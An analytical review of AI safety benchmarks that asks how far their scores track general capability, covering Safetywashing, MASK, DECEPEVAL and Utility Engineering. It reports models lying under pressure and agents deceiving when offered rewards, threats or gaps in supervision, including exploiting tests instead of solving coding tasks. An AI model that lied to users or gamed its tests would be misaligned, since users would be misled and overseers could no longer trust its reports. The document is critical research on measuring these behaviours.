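| Jailbreaks found by optimisation (GCG) | Resists more attacks | −0.284 | −0.615 |
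| WMDP | Knows less about weapons and cyberattacks | −0.886 | −0.906 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Older adversarial benchmarks, which alter the wording of ordinary questions, gave very different results from jailbreak benchmarks. Scores on one of the older benchmarks, AdvGLUE, had a correlation of 0.655 with capability. The correlation for the original questions was 0.617, so altering the wording did not weaken it.

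The result for WMDP follows from its scoring. The benchmark tests for hazardous knowledge, and models that know more get lower scores. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the capability that lets a model tutor chemistry students can also help someone do harm. So whether knowledge raises or lowers a safety score depends partly on what the benchmark's designers count as safe.

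Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that ethics benchmarks differ according to whether they test knowledge or propensity. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do. A model could know that flattery is dishonest and still agree with a mistaken user. But the comparison includes only one knowledge benchmark and two propensity benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues warn against relying on such a distinction without measuring the correlation with capabilities.

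The paper's appendix supports this warning. The five parts of ETHICS all test moral knowledge, yet their correlations with capability range from 0.388 for questions about duties to 0.750 for questions about utilitarian judgements. TruthfulQA's correlation varies even more, depending on the scoring rule. It is 0.812 for the multiple-choice version. When chat models write their own answers, it is 0.328 if GPT-4o judges only whether the answers are true, and 0.729 if they must also be informative. A model that answers "I have no comment" passes the truth-only test but fails the other, so much of the link with capability depends on whether evasion counts as success.

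Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, give further evidence that format matters. They collected results for 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and asked what makes two benchmarks rank models alike. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings more strongly than a shared subject did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). All twelve benchmarks used for the capabilities score in *Safetywashing* are scored against an answer key, as are ETHICS and multiple-choice TruthfulQA. Some of the correlation between those two and the capabilities score may therefore come from skill at that kind of test. But format can't explain all the correlations. MT-Bench has free-form answers graded by a language model, yet it correlates with the capabilities score at 0.787, and the sycophancy test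 correlates negatively even though it has fixed options.

### Base models and chat models

Ren and colleagues say that their findings do not change markedly among base models. This is true for ETHICS, TruthfulQA and sycophancy, but not for jailbreaks. The correlation for human-written jailbreaks is −0.792 among base models and −0.314 among chat models. It is probably more negative among base models because they have not been trained to refuse, so stronger ones give more competent answers to harmful requests. Refusal training weakens this pattern but does not reverse it.

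The bias benchmark BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous half, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say that it can't tell. In the longer version of the study by Ren and colleagues, the correlation with capability changes sign, from +0.308 for base models to −0.373 for chat models. In the NeurIPS version, which used 22 chat models and fourteen capability benchmarks, the chat figure was +0.29. The choice of models and benchmarks may explain the difference, but a copying error is also possible, because the longer version gives exactly −0.373 for another bias test too. Either way, BBQ is weak evidence that bias is unrelated to capability.

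The other half of BBQ adds the missing information to the text, so the questions test reading comprehension. Scores on this half correlate with capability at 0.768 among chat models and 0.836 among base models.

### How the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets 70% of answers right when it states 70% confidence. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to check a model's work. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which Ren and colleagues use to show how a safety measure can partly measure capability.

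Suppose a model answers a question with confidence c, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score for its chosen answers is the average of (c − y)², so lower is better. Write a(c) for the share of answers that are right among those given with confidence c. The score then splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(c-y)^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\big[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

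The first part is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second part remains even when that gap is zero, and it shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%.

A model that is right 60% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.6 has a calibration error of zero and a refinement term of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model that is right 90% of the time and always states 0.9 also has a calibration error of zero, but its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The Brier score therefore improves from 0.24 to 0.09 with no change in calibration.

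A worse-calibrated model can even get a better Brier score. If the second model stated a confidence of only 0.7, its calibration error would be 0.2² = 0.04 and its Brier score 0.13, still far better than the perfectly calibrated weaker model's 0.24.

The effect is very large among real chat models. On MMLU questions, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while RMS calibration error, the square root of the Brier score's first part alone, had a correlation of only 0.201. (Both figures are oriented so that positive means more accurate models do better, and both use accuracy on the same questions instead of the capabilities score.) The separation is less clear on other datasets. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the correlation for RMS calibration error was 0.479, above the study's threshold for a low correlation. After Ren and colleagues rescaled the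 models' confidence to fit the data better, it dropped to −0.070.

Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error in place of the Brier score, but this omits the Brier score's refinement term, which reflects more than accuracy. Suppose two models are each right 75% of the time. One gives 0.75 confidence for every answer. The other gives 1.0 for half its answers, all of them right, and 0.5 for the rest, half of them right. Both have zero calibration error, but only the second model's confidence scores help a user decide which answers to check. The refinement term captures this difference (0.19 for the first model, 0.125 for the second). It would be better to compare models on both calibration error and the refinement term, along with accuracy.

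### What a high correlation implies

The calibration example is persuasive because the formula shows where accuracy enters the score. For ETHICS or TruthfulQA, the only evidence is the correlation. Ren and colleagues write that a high correlation indicates that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". That inference needs more support, because a high correlation could also arise if capability makes models safer in the way the benchmark tests, or if developers do more safety work on their stronger models.

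A commenter, shash42, raised the third possibility in response to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post that accompanied the study. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have more safety research to draw on. The correlation would then reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmark. For instance, if developers began to remove hazardous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. shash42 added that a researcher could deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by adding models with unusual amounts of safety training.

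In reply, adamk, one of the study's co-authors, agreed that the correlations do not show a causal or intrinsic connection and that they depend on the models and benchmarks studied. He defended them as a practical first step towards identifying which safety problems will persist as models improve, and said the method makes most sense for models with the same kind of training, or even from one family.

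The base models offer a partial test of this objection because they lack the safety training that developers add to chat models. Their scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA still correlate with capability at about 0.70, so extra safety training for stronger models can't be the main explanation for those two benchmarks. The objection fits jailbreaks much better, since the correlation there differs greatly between base and chat models. This difference shows that training can change how a safety score relates to capability.

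Correlations with capability also don't show whether two safety benchmarks have anything else in common. ETHICS correlates with the capabilities score at 0.822 and TruthfulQA at 0.812, so they would correlate with each other at 0.67 if capability were all they shared. Those two figures allow an actual correlation anywhere from 0.34 to 1.00. A correlation well above 0.67 would suggest some further link, perhaps in how developers train models to be careful. The same reasoning applies to resistance to sycophancy and resistance to TAP jailbreaks, which both decline as models get stronger. Capability alone would make them correlate at +0.29. Ren and colleagues did not compute partial correlations between safety benchmarks, so their study can't settle such questions.

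Desai and colleagues did compare safety benchmarks with each other. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. This supports the broad finding of *Safetywashing* on a newer panel. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor either, but they propose doing so in future work by adjusting each benchmark for the first principal component.

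In Desai and colleagues' data, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. When they predicted models' answers to individual questions, refusal and over-refusal needed separate traits more than any other pair of subjects did. However, their single-trait model could not represent an inverse relationship, and they mention reversing scores only for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The result may therefore reflect a single tendency towards caution, which helps on refusal tests and hurts on over-refusal tests. If so, a low correlation between refusal and capability would not prove that refusal scores measure good judgement about what to refuse.

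### Does a gain from capability count as safety progress?

If a larger model repeats fewer popular falsehoods than a smaller one, its users benefit, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they are concerned with what they call differential safety progress, meaning improvements in safety that are disproportionate to improvements in other properties. They argue that if truthfulness improves anyway as models grow, safety researchers should spend their time on problems that growth won't solve. They add that greater general capability may not make AI safer overall, because the same models also learn more about weapons.

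adamk and colleagues base this advice on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods which exploit growing computing power tend to overtake methods which don't. *The Sweet Lesson* draws a different conclusion from the same observation, that solutions to AI safety should themselves scale with compute. One of its examples is a debate between AI assistants, designed so that a longer debate gives people more confidence that the assistants are being honest. If a method like that worked, safety would rise with the compute spent on it.

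In the conference version of their paper, Ren and colleagues say that developers should ideally find training methods that make every relevant safety property correlate highly with capability. A high correlation is then both a reason to distrust a safety claim and a goal for safety research. These two views are compatible because they concern different questions. Someone deciding what to work on next wants to know whether a problem will go away as models improve, while someone checking a developer's claim wants to know whether a particular technique made a difference. For the second question, the useful comparison is between models of similar capability with and without the technique.

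Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if its score rises a lot with capability, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee. Suppose models rank in almost the same order on a safety benchmark as on capability, but the strongest and weakest differ by only two points. The correlation is close to 1, yet a technique that adds ten points will stand out. If the models differ by fifty points, a somewhat larger model could gain ten without any safety technique. adamk broadly agreed and said that the paper could have made this argument explicitly.

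Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, that researchers design benchmarks with low correlations, and that developers claim safety progress only when it is differential. The first recommendation is useful and easy to follow. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports such correlations for tests of AI agents. The second could favour unreliable benchmarks if researchers follow it mechanically, because noise also lowers correlations. Suppose a property correlates at 0.80 with capability, but only a quarter of the variation in its benchmark score is reliable. The observed correlation will be 0.80 × √0.25 = 0.40, which is Ren and colleagues' threshold. Benchmark designers should therefore report reliability too. adamk and colleagues more constructively suggest splitting a mixed property such as truthfulness, and testing honesty or calibration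 separately from accuracy.

Researchers could also keep the existing benchmarks and adjust for capability, or compare safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that either practice would last. They note that early research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for capability, but later work returned to measures that did not. They also note that Google DeepMind reported the reading-comprehension half of BBQ as a safety result for its Gemma models, although BBQ's creators had included that half only for comparison. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result that companies published with a new model, and that this accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

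## Honesty under pressure and model scale

The forum post that accompanied *Safetywashing* suggested testing honesty separately from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this. It counts a model as honest if the model's statements match its beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. TruthfulQA mostly rewards true beliefs, which helps explain why its scores rise with capability.

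### How MASK detects a lie

MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A human-written pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false without directly telling it to lie. For example, the model might have to write a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. Ren and colleagues also ask the model the question neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

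Another language model then identifies the position each answer takes. The tested model's statement under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and as honest if it matches. If the tested model evades the question or has no consistent belief, the example counts as neither. Accuracy measures whether the belief is true, so a model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is honest but inaccurate.

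These labels are reasonably reliable. They agreed with hand labels in 86.4% of 150 checked examples. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true, its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

Most of the models lied often. Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was openly honest more often than any other model, but in only 47.6% of examples.

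### The correlation with training compute

Ren and colleagues compared honesty and accuracy with training compute across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families. The rank correlation with compute was 0.873 for accuracy and −0.599 for honesty (reported as 87.3% and −59.9%). They conclude in the main text that scale does not make models more honest, which the data support well. In a figure caption in the appendix, they make the stronger claim that models become more dishonest as they scale. That claim needs evidence that scale itself lowers honesty, rather than something else that differs between small and large models.

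If compute were the only link between accuracy and honesty, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with compute, 0.873 × −0.599 = −0.52. In the scores Ren and colleagues published for 32 models, the correlation is −0.55. The two sets of models differ slightly, but there seems to be little link between accuracy and honesty beyond what compute explains.

The 27 models are not independent. At least 18 of them must be Llama or Qwen models, because the results table contains only nine from the other three families. Even if all 27 were independent, a correlation of −0.599 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to −0.8.

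### Models with fewer beliefs to contradict

The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies, so every example on which a model has no belief counts as honest. If one model has stable beliefs on 40% of the propositions and another on 90%, and each lies in half of those cases, their honesty scores will be 80% and 55%, although they are equally prone to lie about what they believe.

Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, has the best honesty score in the table, 86.9%, but it was openly honest in only 13.9% of examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score was 73.4%. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models pass the belief-consistency checks more often.

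In an appendix, they adjust for this problem by leaving out the examples on which a model has no belief. The correlation with compute becomes weaker but stays negative. They also run each pressure prompt ten times and count a lie if the model lies in any run. After the same adjustment, this stricter score has no correlation with compute.

The second result is hard to interpret because the stricter score penalises erratic models. A model with a 10% chance of lying on each run would lie at least once in ten runs about 65% of the time. With ten runs instead of one, the smallest Qwen2.5 model's lying rate rose from 15.4% to 41.1%, while the largest model's rose only from 49.2% to 61.9%. If small models are more erratic, the stricter score could hide a real decline in honesty with scale.

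Even the simpler adjustment doesn't make the comparison fully fair, because it leaves each model with a different set of questions. A small model's set probably covers mostly well-known facts, while a large model's also includes obscure facts, which may be easier to misstate under pressure. It would be better to compare the models only on propositions they all have beliefs about.

The published scores allow a similar check within model families. The table below shows how often a model lied when it took a clear position, excluding cases with a missing belief or an evasive answer.

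| Model | Openly honest | Lied | Neither | Lies as a share of clear positions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 49% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 51% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 52% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 57% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 64% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 60% | 63.7% |
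| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 68% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 23.5% | 57.7% | 56% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.1% | 43.5% | 29.4% | 62% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% | 72.1% |

Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share of lies rises from 49% to 68%, so missing beliefs can't be the whole explanation. The same holds across all 32 models, where the correlation between accuracy and honesty is −0.55 on the original score and −0.49 when honesty is measured as the share of clear positions that are honest. The percentage of openly honest answers hardly correlates with accuracy (+0.10). More accurate models take a clear position more often, and the additional positions are mostly lies.

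The smallest model's 49% lying rate may not mean that it resists pressure. A model whose statements had nothing to do with its beliefs would also contradict them about half the time on yes-or-no propositions. Lying in MASK also takes some skill, because the model has to understand the situation and work out which falsehood would help, so MASK, like R-Judge, partly tests capability. Some of the rise from 49% to 68% could therefore come from better comprehension of the pressure prompt rather than a greater willingness to deceive.

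### Family, release date and post-training

Ren and colleagues do not adjust for model family, release date or post-training (the instruction and safety training that follows pretraining). The Qwen2.5 models belong to one generation, so release date and differences between developers can't explain the trend among them. In the Llama 3.1 family, though, the largest model lies much less than the middle one and evades more. The largest model's accuracy is 72.1%, so it had beliefs about most of the propositions, and many of the examples in which it was neither honest nor lying must be evasions. Lying also falls between the larger Qwen1.5 models, from 47.8% for the 72B model to 35.6% for the 110B model.

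Post-training can change honesty a lot without a comparable change in pretraining compute. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was built on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, but R1 lied in 42.9% of examples and V3 in 53.5%. Ren and colleagues raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by 12.2 percentage points just by adding a line telling it to be honest and truthful, whereas the scores of the smallest and largest Llama 2 models differ by only 5.2 points.

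A model's values may also matter. Ren and colleagues used each model's choices between short descriptions of outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a report, to estimate how much it prefers honest outcomes to dishonest ones. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less. The correlation was −0.519, and it was stronger when examples in which the model lacked a belief were excluded. This raw correlation needs the same adjustments as the correlation with compute.

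Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reran MASK on 18 newer models, scoring honesty only where both the belief and the statement under pressure were clear. Among the open models, accuracy tended to rise with size, but honesty did not rise consistently, and its trend differed between model families. In the Qwen2.5 family, honesty fell from 60.1% at 7B to 52.4% at 32B and 48.1% at 72B. In the Llama 3.1 family, it was 56.2% for both the 8B and 70B models and 70.6% for the 405B model.

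Shanghai AI Lab reports results for 21 configurations, because it ran some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Across all 21, honesty and accuracy have a rank correlation of +0.20. Removing the three Claude entries reverses the sign, to −0.20. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same accuracy, 85.4% and 84.5%, but their honesty scores are 93.5% and 48.7%. Something other than factual knowledge must account for that gap, and Shanghai AI Lab suggests that alignment training explains Claude's higher score. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on honesty. It lowered the score from 74.2% to 69.0% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and raised it from 45.3% to 52.3% in Qwen3 32B.

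The negative correlation in the original panel therefore doesn't show that scale generally makes models less honest. Scale may have that effect within Qwen2.5, where the trend is steady and remains when the scoring is changed. In other families, either scale has no such effect or the developer's other choices outweigh it.

### Other kinds of honesty

Honesty can also mean admitting what one doesn't know. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *From Values to Benchmarks*, which evaluates more than 30 models for Dutch public bodies. They had language models generate prompts from a set of examples, then filtered and corrected them by hand. This left 530 prompts that a model should not simply answer, for example because the question rests on a false premise or lacks essential information. The honesty score is the share of prompts on which the model acknowledges the limitation.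 They measured factuality separately, with Dutch translations of three standard benchmarks.

Across all models, honesty rises slightly with factuality, but GPT-5 has the highest factuality score (0.76) and the lowest honesty score (0.14). Mistral Medium 2505 is similar, at 0.75 and 0.21. Two older or smaller models, GPT-4o and Mistral Small 24B, have honesty scores of 0.43 and 0.41. Samson and colleagues suspect that recent training rewards confident answers because users find them helpful.

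Samson and colleagues also write that the most capable models appear to trade honesty for factuality. A handful of models from two developers is thin evidence for this. GPT-5 Nano is much less factual than GPT-5 but falls in the same lowest band for honesty, so GPT-5's low score may reflect how OpenAI trained this generation rather than how capable the model is. The test conditions may also matter, since the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest available level. Some prompts ask for specialised knowledge, and a stronger model might be able to answer a few of those correctly.

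*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models for deception when acting as AI agents, using 1,532 tasks. Each task has a neutral version and a version that adds a reason to deceive, such as a reward, a threat or a gap in supervision, but otherwise keeps the same facts and tools. Comparing one model's behaviour on the two versions removes much of the effect of its general ability, because the underlying task is the same.

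The added inducement increased deception in every model, by an average of 41.6 percentage points. Its relation to capability depended on the task:

- When agents had to report the results of using tools, stronger models generally deceived less.
- In coding, where deception includes exploiting the tests instead of solving the problem, stronger models deceived slightly more.
- In long tasks, most models deceived so often under inducement that capability could hardly separate them. Five of the nine had rates of 94% or more.

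Xu and colleagues used a different benchmark as the capability proxy for each kind of task, so some of the contrast may come from the proxies. The panel also has only nine models, so a rank correlation must be about 0.7 or larger to differ reliably from zero, and some of the models are closely related. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had the two highest rates of deception in the coding tasks with inducements, at 68.1% and 64.4%, and their rates in the tool tasks were nearly identical. This pair could account for much of the weak upward trend in coding.

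### A control that every model passes

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*) planned to check whether capability explained their results, but their capability test was too easy for this. They gave 14 models 3,000 questions about invented people and places, events after the models' training, obscure facts, and documents with the relevant value blacked out. Their Epistemic Honesty Quotient combines how often a model holds back or hedges, how often it avoids stating a falsehood outright, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy when it answers. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

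For the capability check, Şenol and colleagues restored the missing value in 259 of the documents and asked the questions again. The models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly, and none made more than five errors. At that rate a model should average about two errors, and chance alone would easily produce a range of zero to five across 14 models. The planned test for real differences between the models found none (p = 0.30), so Şenol and colleagues did not report the correlation between capability and honesty, as their analysis plan required.

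That was the right decision, because a correlation with such a control would have been misleading. If the differences between scores on a test are almost entirely noise, the test's reliability is close to zero, and it will tend to correlate little with anything. A reader could easily take the weak correlation as evidence that capability doesn't matter.

Adjusting for the test would have failed in the same way, because the test is an extremely poor proxy for capability. If an easy test correlates at just 0.1 with capability, adjusting for it barely changes the correlation of 0.56 in the earlier example, even though capability alone produced that correlation. A researcher might then report that the link "survives a control for capability".

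The easy test rules out the explanation that low honesty scores arose because some models couldn't find a value in a short document. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 questions correctly but came twelfth of 14 on honesty, with a score of 0.41. The models also weren't refusing indiscriminately on the paired documents, since in 95.8% of pairs a model declined to give the value when it was missing and gave it correctly when it was there. The other three kinds of question had no such check, so a high score on invented people, for example, could still come partly from a habit of refusing.

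Şenol and colleagues also point out that honesty scores vary 26 times as much as scores on the capability test. This is weak evidence about capability in general, because scores vary little on any test that every model passes. Models that differ greatly in reasoning or knowledge could all get 99% on such a test. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that a harder test might well correlate with honesty.

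The researchers considered using published MMLU-Pro or GPQA scores instead. But some models had no published scores, and many of the scores that existed came from runs with reasoning or tools, which the honesty test did not allow. The researchers recommend giving all the models the same, harder set of capability tests under the same conditions as the honesty questions.

The best clue so far is the models' ranking. The four Claude models take the top four places, with scores from 0.78 to 0.81, and the next model, DeepSeek V4, has 0.59. General capability is unlikely to explain that gap, because one of the four is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024 that few people would expect to beat DeepSeek V4 on a hard benchmark. The automatic scoring favoured Claude somewhat, but the same four models stayed on top when people relabelled a sample of 560 answers. General capability may still explain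 differences within a family, since the newer model scored higher in all four pairs of older and newer models, by 0.05 on average.

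## Consistent preferences and benchmark performance

A model's preferences are coherent if its choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. If it prefers a car to a kayak and a kayak to a mug, it should also prefer the car to the mug. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) found that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. The correlations are strong, but models that only got better at answering the questions would show much the same pattern.

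### How to measure coherence

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. A model sees two of them and must say which it prefers, answering only "A" or "B". It compares each pair 20 times, with the order swapped for half of them because some models favour a particular letter.

They then fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average value plus random variation, and assumes that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is

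$$\Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here μ is an outcome's average value, σ is the standard deviation of its random variation, and Φ(d) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below d. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 92% of the time. With the same averages but standard deviations of 2, it does so only 64% of the time.

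The study tests coherence in three main ways. The first is decisiveness, the share of answers that go to the favoured outcome in each pair, averaged over all pairs. The second is transitivity, which it measures by how often three randomly chosen outcomes form a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. The third is how often the fitted values predict the favoured outcome in pairs not used for the fitting.

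In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o had a decisiveness of 90.3% and a held-out accuracy of 92.0%. Random answers gave 58.7% and 50.3%. Their decisiveness is above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly ten and ten. GPT-4o's choices formed cycles about 2.5% of the time.

The main text describes 23 models, 18 open and five proprietary, but an appendix lists 33 for most experiments, 23 of which are Llama or Qwen models. The paper uses accuracy on MMLU as a proxy for capability.

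| Property | What the study measured | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Average share of answers for the favoured outcome | +0.80 |
| Transitivity | Logarithm of the probability of a cycle | −0.79 |
| Fit to one ranking | Accuracy on held-out pairs | +0.76 |
| Expected utility | Gap between the value of a gamble and the average value of its outcomes | −0.87 |
| Instrumental value | Failure to value situations by what they lead to | −0.66 |
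| Utility maximisation | How often free-form answers name the outcome with the highest fitted value | +0.87 |

The negative correlations also indicate that higher-scoring models are more coherent, because those measures count failures. With 23 independent models, a correlation of 0.76 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 0.9. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, even though some of the models are related.

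### More coherent values or fewer mistakes

Stronger models may form more coherent values, or they may read the paired questions more accurately and answer with less noise. In the second case, the tests partly measure capability.

Suppose a model always ranks the car above the kayak and the kayak above the mug, but gives the wrong letter with probability e. Its three answers form a cycle if only the car–mug answer is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)². They also form a cycle if the other two answers are wrong and that one is right, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total is

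$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

A model with 30% error gives intransitive answers on 21% of triples and has a decisiveness of about 70%. A second model with the same ranking but only 5% error gives intransitive answers on 4.75% of triples and has a decisiveness of about 95%. A researcher who saw only these figures might conclude that the second model had far more coherent values.

That example uses single answers, and repeating the question removes much of this kind of error. If each of 20 answers has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 3% of the time. Independent errors would therefore lower decisiveness a lot but hardly affect held-out accuracy, which uses the majority answer. Errors lower held-out accuracy much only if they persist across repetitions. For example, a weak model might misread a pair the same way each time, or always answer "A", which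 leaves a ten–ten split and no preference to predict.

We can't use the Thurstonian model to tell whether values or noise changed. Doubling every average and standard deviation leaves all the probabilities the same, so strong preferences with a lot of noise are indistinguishable from weak preferences with little noise.

MMLU also has models choose between lettered options, so a habit of favouring one letter would lower both scores. Adjusting for MMLU wouldn't solve the problem, because the claim is about capability itself. A better control would be each model's error rate on pairs with an obvious answer, such as receiving $10 or $1,000, asked in the same format.

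Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by choosing the same letter whichever way the options are ordered. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was close to indifferent at $3,000, but it doesn't show that a much weaker model that often answers "A" has understood the options.

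*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gives some idea of how much these habits matter. On items from Quora, a question-and-answer site, the probability of a cycle had a correlation of −0.67 with capability across 20 models. Without the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60 across 14 models, and the rank correlation was −0.43, which is not statistically significant. With the same exclusion, the correlation on items from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, was only −0.25 across 13 models. Excluding models also narrows the range of capability, which by itself weakens correlations. The paper treats the unfiltered results as more representative, because choices are incoherent whether or not position bias causes them. That is reasonable for judging how coherent the choices are, but we learn little about a model's values if it ignores the options.

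There is better evidence that large models' answers reflect more than noise. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept similar preferences when Mazeika and colleagues changed the language, wording or labels of the questions. The researchers also trained simple linear predictors on the internal activations of three Llama models. The predictors for the largest model predicted its preferences almost as well as the fitted values did, while those for the smallest did little better than chance. The large model therefore seems to represent something about each outcome that guides its choices. The small model's result is ambiguous, because a predictor will also fail if the model's answers are mostly errors.

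Some inconsistency may have a cause other than noise or misreading. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether the choices of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fit one ranking plus random noise. If they do, and the noise affects every outcome equally, a model that picks A over B 76% of the time and B over C 57% of the time must pick A over C at least 76% of the time. On a set of moral dilemmas, gpt-oss-20b broke this rule more than sampling error could explain.

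This rules out equal noise around one ranking, but not necessarily the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, in which some outcomes vary more than others. For instance, if three outcomes have averages of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, the model would prefer the first to the second with a probability of 76%, the second to the third with 57%, and the first to the third with only 63%.

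### Why the correlations are not separate evidence

Each of the six properties in the table tracks capability, so they will also tend to correlate with one another, and the six findings may not be independent evidence for the same conclusion. Capability alone would make decisiveness and held-out accuracy correlate at 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.61, the product of their correlations with MMLU, so a correlation of that size would add no new evidence.

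The measures also share data. Decisiveness, cycles and held-out accuracy all come from the same kind of forced choice, and the other three tests rely on values fitted to such choices. If a weak model's answers are noisy, its fitted values will be inaccurate. It will then seem to misjudge gambles and to pick outcomes other than those it values most, so noisy answers alone could produce all six correlations.

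Noise could also explain why the fitted values of more capable models resemble each other more, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute mainly to shared training data. If all models had the same values, but the reliability of the fitted values were 0.5 for weak models and 0.9 for strong ones, the fitted values of two weak models would correlate at 0.5 and those of two strong models at 0.9.

*AI Revealed Preferences* repeated its correlations with six more capability indices, but these probably rank models in much the same order, so they add little independent evidence. A stronger test would compare models with similar benchmark scores and similar error rates on obvious pairs. If decisiveness still predicted how well those models handled gambles, capability and careful reading would not fully explain the correlation.

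### Varying one property at a time

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence differently. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 draft a ladder for each, with seven versions ordered from worst to best that differ in one property, such as the severity of a recession. People and GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders, and 100 remained.

Each model compared every version with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, making each comparison 20 times. A model that prefers a moderate recession to some other event should also prefer a mild recession to that event. For each combination of ladder and comparison statement, the researchers checked whether the model's preference for the ladder outcome ever dropped as the outcome improved. The main score is the share of these 3,000 combinations with no drop.

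| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – |

A base version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1%, and the average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. The test is demanding because a single drop across six steps is enough to fail. If the steps were independent, a model that got 92% of them right would pass only about 60% of the time, so the 59.5% average is compatible with mostly orderly choices. In 95.1% of cases, a version's place on its ladder helped to predict held-out choices.

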